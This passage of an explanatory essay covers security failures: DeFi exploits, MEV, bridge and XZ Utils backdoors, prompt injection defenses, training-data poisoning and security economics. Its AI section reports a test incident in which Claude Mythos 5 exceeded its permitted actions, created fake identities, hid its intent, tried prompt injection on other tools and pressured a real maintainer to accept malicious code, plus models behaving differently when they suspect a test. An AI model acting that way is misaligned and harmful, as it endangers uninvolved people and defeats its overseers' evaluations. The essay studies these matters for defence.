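Projects can require a delay between a vote and its effect, which gives other members time to react. Werner and colleagues consider this a technical fix that often leaves the incentive to attack in place. Control of a project may be worth more than the tokens needed to win it. At Build Finance, for example, someone passed a proposal to take over the project's token contract, created new tokens at will and traded them for the other assets in several pools.

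Specialist firms had audited many of these contracts before the attacks. The survey lists 28 technical exploits between February 2020 and October 2021, 18 of them against protocols (sets of contracts that together provide one service) that had been audited. Three of those 18 hit the same lender, bZx, so the 28 exploits affected 26 protocols, 16 of which had been audited.

| Type of attack | Incidents | Audited beforehand | Losses, in millions of dollars |
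|---|---|---|---|
| Price manipulation in one transaction | 10 | 7 | 209 |
| Logical bug | 13 | 7 | 112 |
| Re-entrancy | 4 | 3 | 34 |
| Vote with borrowed tokens | 1 | 1 | none recorded |

These figures show that an audit did not guarantee safety, even against re-entrancy, which auditors knew well. The table leaves out every protocol that nobody exploited, so it can't show whether audits reduce risk. A single attack on the lender Cream accounts for $130 million of the losses from price manipulation. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* reports that costly exploits were still common in 2026, despite audits and contests in which independent auditors compete to find flaws.

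### Profit from the order of transactions

An attacker can also profit by choosing the order in which correct trades run. A transaction normally waits in a public queue before it takes effect. The operator who assembles the next block decides which transactions go in and in what order. Miners did this on Ethereum until 2022, and validators do it now. Traders can influence the order by offering a higher fee.

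Suppose a customer wants to spend $100,000 in the pool that holds 1,000,000 tokens and $1,000,000. Left alone, the trade would bring 90,909 tokens. An attacker who sees it in the queue places one trade just before it and another just after:

1. The attacker spends $100,000 and receives 90,909 tokens.
2. The customer's trade runs at the higher price and brings only 75,758 tokens.
3. The attacker sells the 90,909 tokens back for about $118,000.

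In this trade, called a sandwich attack, the attacker makes about $18,000 before fees and the customer gets a sixth fewer tokens, even though the pool applies its formula correctly each time. The customer can set a minimum number of tokens, below which the trade fails, but the attacker can still profit by reducing what the customer receives to that minimum.

Daian, who had analysed the attack on The DAO, studied the practice with colleagues in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019). Werner and colleagues take from that work the term miner extractable value (MEV), meaning the money available to whoever controls the order of trades. An operator can collect it almost without risk, whereas another trader may lose a bidding contest over fees or have the operator reorder the trades.

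MEV can also threaten the blockchain that the contracts run on. A proof about a contract assumes that the blockchain will keep the transactions it has recorded. If past blocks contain enough extractable value, a miner may profit by building an alternative version of recent history and collecting the money there. *Flash Boys 2.0* calls this a time-bandit attack. In the notation E ⇒ S, the money in the contracts can then be an incentive to make the assumption E false.

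### Mango Markets and the law of fraud

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes how he traded with himself to inflate the price of MNGO, the platform's own token, and used contracts tied to that price as security for loans. Some of the trades that moved the price took place on other exchanges, so they could not all fit into one blockchain transaction. In Werner and colleagues' terms, this was an economic exploit. Eisenberg called it a "successful and legal trading strategy".

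If that were right, attackers could ignore the risk of prison when deciding whether to attack. A jury disagreed in 2024 and convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, in what the U.S. Department of Justice called its first case of open-market manipulation in cryptocurrency. In 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions.

The judge set aside the two commodities convictions because the case belonged in another court. As the law firm WeirFoulds explains, Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and prosecutors had not shown a sufficient connection to New York. The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because that crime requires a false statement that matters to the victim. Mango Markets had no terms of service and, in the judge's reading, nothing that made users promise to repay. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" the judge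 wrote. Prosecutors argued that Eisenberg had implied that the collateral was valuable, but the platform had measured its value automatically, so Eisenberg had made no false statement about it.

The ruling gives only limited support to the idea that "code is law", meaning that users may do anything a contract allows. The court found that Eisenberg had manipulated the market, and Law360's *3 rulings show hurdles to proving market manipulation fraud* (2025) notes that prosecutors could bring the manipulation charge in another district. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) adds that the court treated the rules in Mango's code as relevant only to conduct on Mango, and judged trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market.

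Prosecutors appealed the acquittal. According to DL News, they argued in their brief of 22 December 2025 that the word "borrow" plainly conveys an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also compared the contract to the software that banks use to approve loans, and argued that people controlled the contract and could change or pause it, as they did after the attack.

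The acquittal still stood on 16 November 2026, when another federal judge, Jessica Clarke, cited the case in acquitting the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno. In April 2023 the brothers, who ran an Ethereum validator, had made about $25 million in 12 seconds from bots that also profit from the order of transactions. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that they exploited a design flaw in MEV-Boost, software that supplies validators with ready-made blocks. Their first trial had ended in November 2025 with a hung jury. Clarke found that the scheme may have gone against the spirit of the design but involved no material misrepresentation, and described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She did not decide whether the brothers acted morally or committed a crime that prosecutors had not charged.

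Both cases depended on what the attackers had communicated, and prosecutors have little basis for a fraud charge when a contract accepts actions without requiring any statement. Written terms of use might give them a stronger basis without changing the code. For now, a wire fraud charge is a weaker deterrent to such attacks than it seemed after the 2024 verdict, although a market manipulation charge remains possible.

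### The falling cost of finding an attack

Someone also has to discover that an attack is possible, which used to take many hours of a specialist's time. For the attack on the lender, the full condition is:

loan − money spent on the trade > cost of holding the price + fees + cost of finding the attack

The left side is $500,000 in the worked example. AI agents reduce the last term on the right. In work that Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave agents a simulated copy of a blockchain and 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each contract for an average of $1.22, or $3,476 in all, and found two exploitable flaws worth $3,694 together, an average profit of $109 per exploit. Both flaws were ordinary coding mistakes. One contract had a function for estimating rewards that also credited them to whoever called it, and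 the other let any caller collect fees meant for someone else. A real attacker used the second flaw four days after the agent found it.

Later agents did better. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation. *CyberChainBench* (2026) found little relation between the price of an attempt and its quality. DeepSeek V4 cost $0.37 per case and scored 36.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $14.92 and scored 20.2%. GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% on the cases of medium difficulty, which typically required several steps with a flash loan, so the agents can find more than simple coding mistakes.

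When searching a contract for flaws costs a few dollars, even contracts that hold only a few thousand dollars become worth attacking. Xiao and colleagues found that the proceeds of past exploits depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and hardly at all on how complex the code was. Developers can use the same agents to look for flaws before they launch a contract, but an attacker needs to find only one contract whose developer didn't do so.

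Cheaper searching matters most for technical exploits, because finding the attack accounts for most of their cost. Xiao and colleagues' agents started with 1,000,000 units of the blockchain's currency and worked on an isolated copy of the blockchain, where no other trader could respond. An attacker who has to hold a false price for 17 minutes on a live market still needs the money to do so, including enough to buy every token that other traders offer.

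## Failures that depend on who supplies the inputs

An attacker has to spend money to keep a false price on a live market. Many programs take inputs that cost far less to supply, such as a file name, a signed message or the text of a web page. The harm such an input can do depends on what the program is allowed to do and on whose behalf it acts.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how a customer's use of a compiler destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, in the late 1970s. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The billing file was in the same directory. A customer who had learned the file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output,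 and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that acts on instructions from someone who lacks that authority. The compiler had permission to write to BILL, which the customer did not have. Hardy argues that the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers granted that permission. The code itself did not change, so anyone inspecting it would have reached the same verdict before and after.

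Checking the file name doesn't solve the problem. A compiler that refused every name in SYSX would block users with a good reason to write there. One that refused only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update it whenever a new one appeared. The problem arose because the compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the customer's, and no way to specify to the operating system which one to use.

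Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the customer supplies another for the file that should receive the debugging output. A customer who has no capability for BILL therefore cannot direct the output there. In the notation S(x, P(x)), the input x lacked information about whose authority a request relies on, and capabilities add it.

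Capabilities don't stop every confused deputy attack, because a stranger's input can still influence how a program uses the capabilities it holds. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved this in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, after giving the first formal definition of freedom from these attacks. They related that definition to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted data does not influence trusted data. A program can enforce this by tracking where each value came from.

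### Well-formed, authentic and true inputs

Suppose the small bank also accepts deposit notices from other banks. A notice arrives that tells it to credit 500 to a customer's account. A check on this notice could establish three different things:

- The notice is well formed if it names an existing account and a positive whole number. The program can tell this from the notice and its own records.
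- It is authentic if it came from the bank it names. The sender attaches a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can compute, and the program checks it with a matching public key.
- It is true if the 500 has actually arrived.

Write m for the notice, σ for its signature and k for the public key. A proof can establish that, for every m and σ:

accept(m, σ) ⇒ well-formed(m) and valid-signature(k, m, σ)

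The program can check a deposit notice's form and, if nobody can forge signatures or steal the key, its origin, but not whether it is true. As with the swindled customer's withdrawal, the program receives the same input whether or not the money has arrived, so it credits the account either way. A proof that it credits only real deposits therefore needs the environment assumption that the other bank signs only true notices.

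A program can check some claims without trusting whoever supplied them. If it is told that 8,633 is 89 times 97, it can multiply the numbers itself. But for most facts about the world, a designer can only choose whom to rely on. Comparing several independent sources replaces the assumption that one source is right with the weaker assumption that they won't all be wrong in the same way.

An instruction is neither true nor false, so the relevant check is whether the person whose authority the program uses wants it carried out. A valid signature doesn't show this. For example, one of the authorised maintainers of the compression library XZ Utils published its sabotaged releases.

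### KelpDAO

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its customers have deposited. Owners can move rsETH between blockchains over a bridge. The bridge's contract on Ethereum holds tokens in escrow and releases them when it receives a message that a matching transfer took place on another blockchain. Because one blockchain cannot read another, the contract relies on an outside service, called a verifier, to read the other blockchain and sign the message. The company LayerZero supplied KelpDAO's messaging software and ran the verifier.

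LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) sets out how the attackers made that verifier sign a false message:

1. On 6 March 2026 they tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading a malicious code repository, and stole session keys that gave access to the company's cloud systems.
2. By 18 April they had altered two of the servers from which the verifier read the other blockchain. These servers gave LayerZero's monitoring tools correct answers and gave the verifier false ones.
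3. That afternoon they flooded an outside provider of the same data with traffic, so the verifier fell back on the two altered servers.
4. About an hour later the verifier signed a message about a transfer that had never happened, and the contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

The message was well formed and authentic but false. The contract checked the signatures against its list of authorised signers, and they were valid. LayerZero found no evidence that anyone had taken the signing keys. The signing service's designers had assumed that the servers it read from would return accurate data. Security firms attribute the attack to North Korean hackers. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reports that about $175 million had moved into two new wallets within three days.

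LayerZero had an interest in clearing its own contracts, but other firms reached the same conclusion about the code. OpenZeppelin, a contract security firm, found that the contracts "performed exactly as written". Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) agrees, though it describes the attack as the compromise of a signer and the escrow as "behind a single key". LayerZero's later forensic account is more precise on this point. The attackers never needed the key, so guarding it better would not have helped.

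A second verifier might have blocked the false message. LayerZero's software lets each application choose how many verifiers must sign. If n verifiers must all sign, a false message succeeds only when all n are wrong, so the proof need only assume that at least one is right. KelpDAO once required two verifiers but later cut this to one, so the safety of the whole escrow depended on LayerZero's verifier never being wrong. Requiring more signatures isn't enough on its own, because two verifiers that read from the same altered servers would both have signed.

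The companies disagreed about who was responsible for that setting. In its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, LayerZero blamed KelpDAO for ignoring advice to use several verifiers. KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's own default and that LayerZero's staff had approved it. According to data KelpDAO cited, about 47% of LayerZero's 2,665 active application contracts required only one verifier (yyctrader, *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*). On 8 May LayerZero apologised for its response and, according to ForkLog, admitted that relying on a single verifier for large transactions had been a mistake. LayerZero no longer lets its verifier serve as the only one, and the verifier now reads from several independent sources that must agree.

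Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification and modelling, argues that a formal model of the whole bridge would have exposed the danger before launch. The engineers would have had to list the verifier as something the system trusts, then ask what happens if it signs a false message. One such message could release the full escrow, which held $1.07 billion. The claim is reasonable because the number of verifiers was a visible setting that the audit of the contracts hadn't covered. But LayerZero says KelpDAO had already heard the warning about single verifiers, so KelpDAO might have learned more from a model about the size of the risk than about its existence. A model also couldn't have shown how easily someone could trick a developer at another company.

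According to SecurityWeek's *$290 Million Kelp DAO Crypto Heist Blamed on North Korea*, people at KelpDAO limited the damage by pausing its contracts after the theft, which blocked a second attempt to take 40,000 rsETH, worth about $95 million.

### Instructions and data in the same channel

The bridge could at least distinguish the message from the signature in its input. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any web page or email it reads as one sequence of text. Developers mark the boundaries between these parts and train the model to give its developer and user priority over text from elsewhere. But this priority is a learned tendency, and no separate mechanism enforces it the way an operating system enforces file permissions.

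Prompt injection is an attack that gives a model text designed to make it follow unintended instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text somewhere the model will read it, such as in a document or on a web page. Companies now connect models to mailboxes, files and payment services, and a model that can act through such tools is called an agent. An agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email is a confused deputy, because it uses its owner's authority for someone who has none. Cross (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider extract data this way without the user doing anything.

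In one large public competition, every model tested was vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, a success rate of about 3%. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across model families and for 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours tested, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to one company's training.

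Newer models resist prompt injection better. The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser-agent scenarios, according to The Decoder. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. Cross reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct injections and 97.13% for indirect ones, based on figures OpenAI released in October 2026. The tests differ, so these results can't be used to rank the models.

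A low attack success rate is less reassuring when the attacker can make many attempts. At 0.5%, an attacker who sends similar messages to 10,000 agents can expect about 50 successes. Repeated attempts against one target also raise the chance of success. VentureBeat reports that, in an Anthropic system card of February 2026, a single attempt against a model operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

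If each attempt had succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.178 and n at 200, the chance of at least one success would be practically 100% if the attempts were independent. The measured figure was lower, so they were not independent. Attacks evidently failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a particular agent that someone has chosen to attack. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is strong evidence of progress, but like any passed test, it covers only what the testers tried. Anthropic wrote of an earlier generation of models that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

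### Separating the plan from the data with CaMeL

CaMeL takes a different approach, which leaves the model as it is and changes the software around it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They built on an earlier idea, the dual-LLM pattern, in which one language model plans and another reads untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's invoice in the inbox and pay it. CaMeL handles this as follows:

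1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs that program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model can't use any tools. It can only return values in a fixed form.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. A value computed from others takes on their labels.
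5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, and it blocks the call or asks the user if the policy doesn't allow it.

The privileged model's program might look like this:

```
1   message = find_email("plumber invoice")
2   bill = ask_quarantined_model(message, "account and amount")
3   pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a fourth line that forwards the inbox to a stranger, because the program was written before either model read the email. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number, and the dual-LLM pattern alone wouldn't prevent that. In CaMeL, the label on the number shows that it came from an email, and a policy can restrict payments to accounts the user has saved. The labels give the interpreter a record of who influenced a request, which Tymshare's operating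 system lacked.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injections planted in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as substantially more secure than three common defences: limiting the tools an agent can use, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after it. The paper also applies CaMeL's design to groups of agents, where an injection that enters through one agent's database can spread to the others.

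The guarantee depends on the interpreter and the policies. Someone has to write the policies, and users who have to approve too many actions may stop reading what they approve. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises the use of a restricted version of Python for the plans, because features such as exceptions and values whose type can change make the plans hard to analyse and hinder strong guarantees about information flow. It proposes a simpler language designed for security. Even a perfect version of the system would not detect a false bill. If a plumber charges for work never done and the plumber's real account is on the saved list, every label is correct and the payment goes through.

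### Proving limits on any model output

CaMeL tracks which inputs influenced an action. Containment verification proves which actions the surrounding software will block, whatever the model outputs, without tracking those influences. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the method to an agentic framework, the program that turns a model's outputs into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool.

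They declare the model in the language Dafny as a procedure with no body. Dafny knows only the type of value the procedure returns, so a proof has to work for every action of that type. It makes no difference whether an injection, a mistake or a hostile model produced the request. Write sᵢ for the state of the framework at step i, aᵢ for the action the model requests, and eᵢ for the effect the framework lets through, which is nothing when it refuses. The theorem is that for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …:

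Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i

The proof starts with a simplified model of the framework that obeys the policy Π for every sequence of actions. It then shows that the detailed model starts in a matching state and that each of that model's steps corresponds to a permitted step of the simplified one. By induction, no run of the detailed model violates the policy.

Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework with four kinds of action. Its policy lets an agent read only files inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. If an injection causes the model to request a file outside that folder, the policy blocks the request.

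The result assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the verified framework. The theorem does not cover faults in the operating system or an agent that can reach the network some other way. The guarantee also weakens as the permitted actions get broader. If an approved tool runs any command it receives, the proof does not limit which commands the agent can run through it. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a second layer of ordinary sandboxing, which isolates the whole process from the rest of the computer.

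AI agents wrote the specifications and proofs. The AI model that derived the safety property normally could not see the framework's code, so it could not merely restate what the code did. In one experiment, the researchers let it see the code for an agent that didn't fit their template, and the resulting formal model left a field blank. The rule about that field was then true because it had nothing to apply to. This empty specification still passed all three of the researchers' quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof.

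The method doesn't cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation, because the policy relates actions, effects and states and doesn't interpret the model's words. If an agent reads a false statement that someone planted in a permitted file and repeats it to its user as fact, it has taken only permitted actions, so the theorem holds. The user may then act on the statement and do something the framework would have blocked the model from doing.

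### Training data as an input

Inputs can also do harm during training. Developers train language models on text from the public web, much of which anyone can write. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in that text to make the trained model misbehave. The attacker can create a backdoor, which stays hidden until the model's input contains a particular trigger phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), although the largest models saw roughly 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor was a fairly harmless one that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. For the largest models, the poison made up about 0.00016% of the training text. A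 hundred documents did not work reliably. These results contradict the common assumption that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

The experiments don't show that 250 documents would be enough for today's much larger models, or for more complicated behaviour such as writing insecure code. In some of the experiments, further training on clean text weakened the backdoor. An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's selection and filtering, which may be harder than writing them. But Moon and Varshney cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which backdoors that the researchers had trained into models survived standard safety training.

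Checking the form and origin of training data does little to prevent poisoning. A poisoned page can be ordinary text from its stated source, and a training program that learns from it is working correctly. But the page changes the model's weights, whereas the false message to KelpDAO left no trace in the contract's code. Studying the weights could therefore reveal a backdoor in principle, even with no record of the training data. In practice, finding one is hard because the model behaves normally until its input contains a phrase that perhaps only the attacker knows.

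## When those who could prevent a failure do not bear its cost

Filtering training data and adding a second verifier to a bridge both cost money. Whether anyone pays for such precautions depends partly on who would lose without them. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as weak technology does. On this view, failures are likely when the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. The paper is often credited with starting the field of security economics, as Anderson notes in his retrospective, *Security Economics* (2012).

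### Liability for cash-machine fraud

Anderson's first example is a customer who disputes a cash withdrawal. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

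A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents losses of L, and the bank bears a share s of those losses. The precaution is worth buying for everyone together when L > C, but the bank gains from it only when:

s · L > C

Two banks with identical cash machines and software may make different decisions about preventing fraud. If a precaution costs £1 million and prevents £3 million of fraud, a bank that bears all the losses will buy it, but a bank that can pass three quarters of them on to customers will not, because it would save only £750,000.

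The comparison comes from Anderson's own earlier survey of a few countries, which differed in more than their liability rules. Later evidence supports the general principle better than it supports the contrast between Britain and the United States. Protecting customers from liability was not enough to make the American system secure. Britain moved to chip cards in the 2000s, while American banks kept the easily copied magnetic stripe for about another decade. By 2012 the United States accounted for about 47% of the world's card fraud losses but only 24% of card spending, according to the Nilson Report, a card industry newsletter.

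A likely reason is that American banks bore most of the losses from counterfeit cards used in shops, but the shops would have had to buy the new terminals. In October 2015 the card networks gave shops a reason to install them by making whichever side had not adopted chips pay for counterfeit fraud. Visa reported in 2019 that such fraud had fallen by 87% at shops that accepted chips. The chips themselves stopped the fraud, though some criminals moved to online purchases, where a chip doesn't help.

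Britain has since moved liability to banks for a type of fraud that no check on the software can reliably detect. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000. The sender's and recipient's banks split the cost, so both now have more reason to look for this fraud. In the first half of 2025, UK Finance, the banks' trade body, recorded fewer cases but larger total losses than a year earlier.

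### Costs that fall on strangers, and buyers who cannot judge quality

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. Anderson cites an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which attackers take over thousands of home computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. A computer's owner might happily spend $100 on software that protects the computer from attack, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon. Varian proposed making the networks that the traffic comes from pay for these attacks, because those networks can put pressure on their users or supply the protective software themselves.

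Even buyers who would pay for their own safety may not get it if they can't recognise it. Anderson explains this with George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and once buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a company that spends heavily on security can't charge more for its product if buyers can't tell it from a careless competitor's.

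Formal verification could help here, because a buyer can run the proof checker without trusting the seller. But the buyer also has to understand what the theorem says. If most buyers see only the words "formally verified", they have the same problem as used-car buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one, and a company that proves something trivial can charge as much as one that proves something useful.

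An outside evaluator could assess the product for buyers, but Anderson found that evaluators paid by the seller tended to be lenient.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most versions of Linux include. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements. During 2022 several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. Collin answered that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project" and mentioned long-term mental health problems. Jia Tan became a maintainer and soon published releases. The accounts that complained had almost no other history online, and many researchers believe they were fake and part of the same operation as Jia Tan. Nobody has publicly established who was behind it.

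In February and March 2024 Jia Tan published two versions containing a backdoor. It worked in stages:

1. The harmful program was hidden in the project's public repository, inside files that looked like sample archives for testing. A compression tool needs damaged archives as test cases, so unreadable data there raised no suspicion.
2. The script that started the process of extracting the program was only in the release files, the packages that Linux distributors download and build. It was missing from the repository, where people normally read the code.
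3. When a distributor built the package, the script inserted the hidden program into the compression library.
4. On some versions of Linux, the server for SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely, loads that library. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could then run commands on the machine.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in late March after noticing that SSH logins were taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions but few computers in everyday use.

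Anyone who read only the human-readable source code in the repository would have missed the backdoor. Comparing the release with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but such releases routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference wasn't alarming in itself. Automatic testing might have helped, but in 2023 Jia Tan had got OSS-Fuzz to test XZ without a feature that the backdoor later used. The harmful program was in the compiled library, so inspecting that library could have exposed it.

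Someone would still have to pay for that inspection. Suppose a careful yearly review of a library costs $200,000 and is worth $1,000 to each of the 1,000 companies that use it. The review is worth $1 million in total, but no company gains by paying for it alone, and each can hope that another will. Collin did the work of protecting everyone else's computers and received none of the savings. Money would have made it easier to resist the pressure to share control, but it would not have ruled out the attack, because a patient attacker can also apply for a paid job.

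### Claude Mythos 5 and a real maintainer

In July 2026 an AI model used similar tactics without being told to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well models could break into a simulated company network and retrieve protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. The testers had given the models open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

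The most serious run went wrong after Mythos 5 failed to break in by the intended routes. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the model found that a server in the simulated network occasionally contacted GitHub, a site where developers share code. It planned to put malicious code into a project there so that the server would download it. The project was real, and its maintainer had nothing to do with the test. When the maintainer rejected the code, Mythos 5 rewrote it, resubmitted it, and used another account to argue for it. According to AISI, the model created several fake identities, edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged them, and tried prompt injection against other AI coding tools. It was still pressing the maintainer when it used up its text allowance.

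The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that several attempts nearly succeeded, and that they failed because people were vigilant, with no technical barrier as a backup.

The open internet connection created an externality. It made the test more realistic, which benefited AISI and everyone who relies on its results, but exposed a volunteer who had not agreed to take part. AISI accepts part of the blame. Its staff had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Nobody was monitoring the runs live for this kind of behaviour, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. The incident then disrupted AISI's own work too. AISI reported in *Building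 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest cyber tests, and resumed most testing only after it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". It attributed the model's persistence to "momentum", an explanation Deutscher quotes. On a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic hypothesizes that these summaries and the model's earlier actions implied that someone had already approved its course.

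*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's tests of what information would have stopped the model. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked it about the situation separately. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it attacked in every sample of the simulation. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

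In its written reasoning, the model often concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task. They acknowledge that their evidence for its cause in training is indirect and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached its decision. Their account is compatible with Anthropic's, since in both, what the model had already done affected how it interpreted new evidence.

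The incident was partly due to a fault in the model, because other models behaved differently in similar situations. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Deploying any of these models without internet access would have protected the maintainer.

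The low rates for newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret, because those models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 reasoned about that possibility in only 2% of samples. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its samples that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might act differently against real targets.

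Outside testers also depend on developers for access. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had for the first time left AISI out of pre-release tests, those of Mythos 5.1. AISI tested the model later, as the results above show.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Products that perform better when they detect a test existed before language models. Regulators used to measure a car's emissions mainly in a laboratory, with the wheels on rollers and the driver following a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software detected these conditions from data such as the speed, the running time and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American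 limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exposed it in September 2015.

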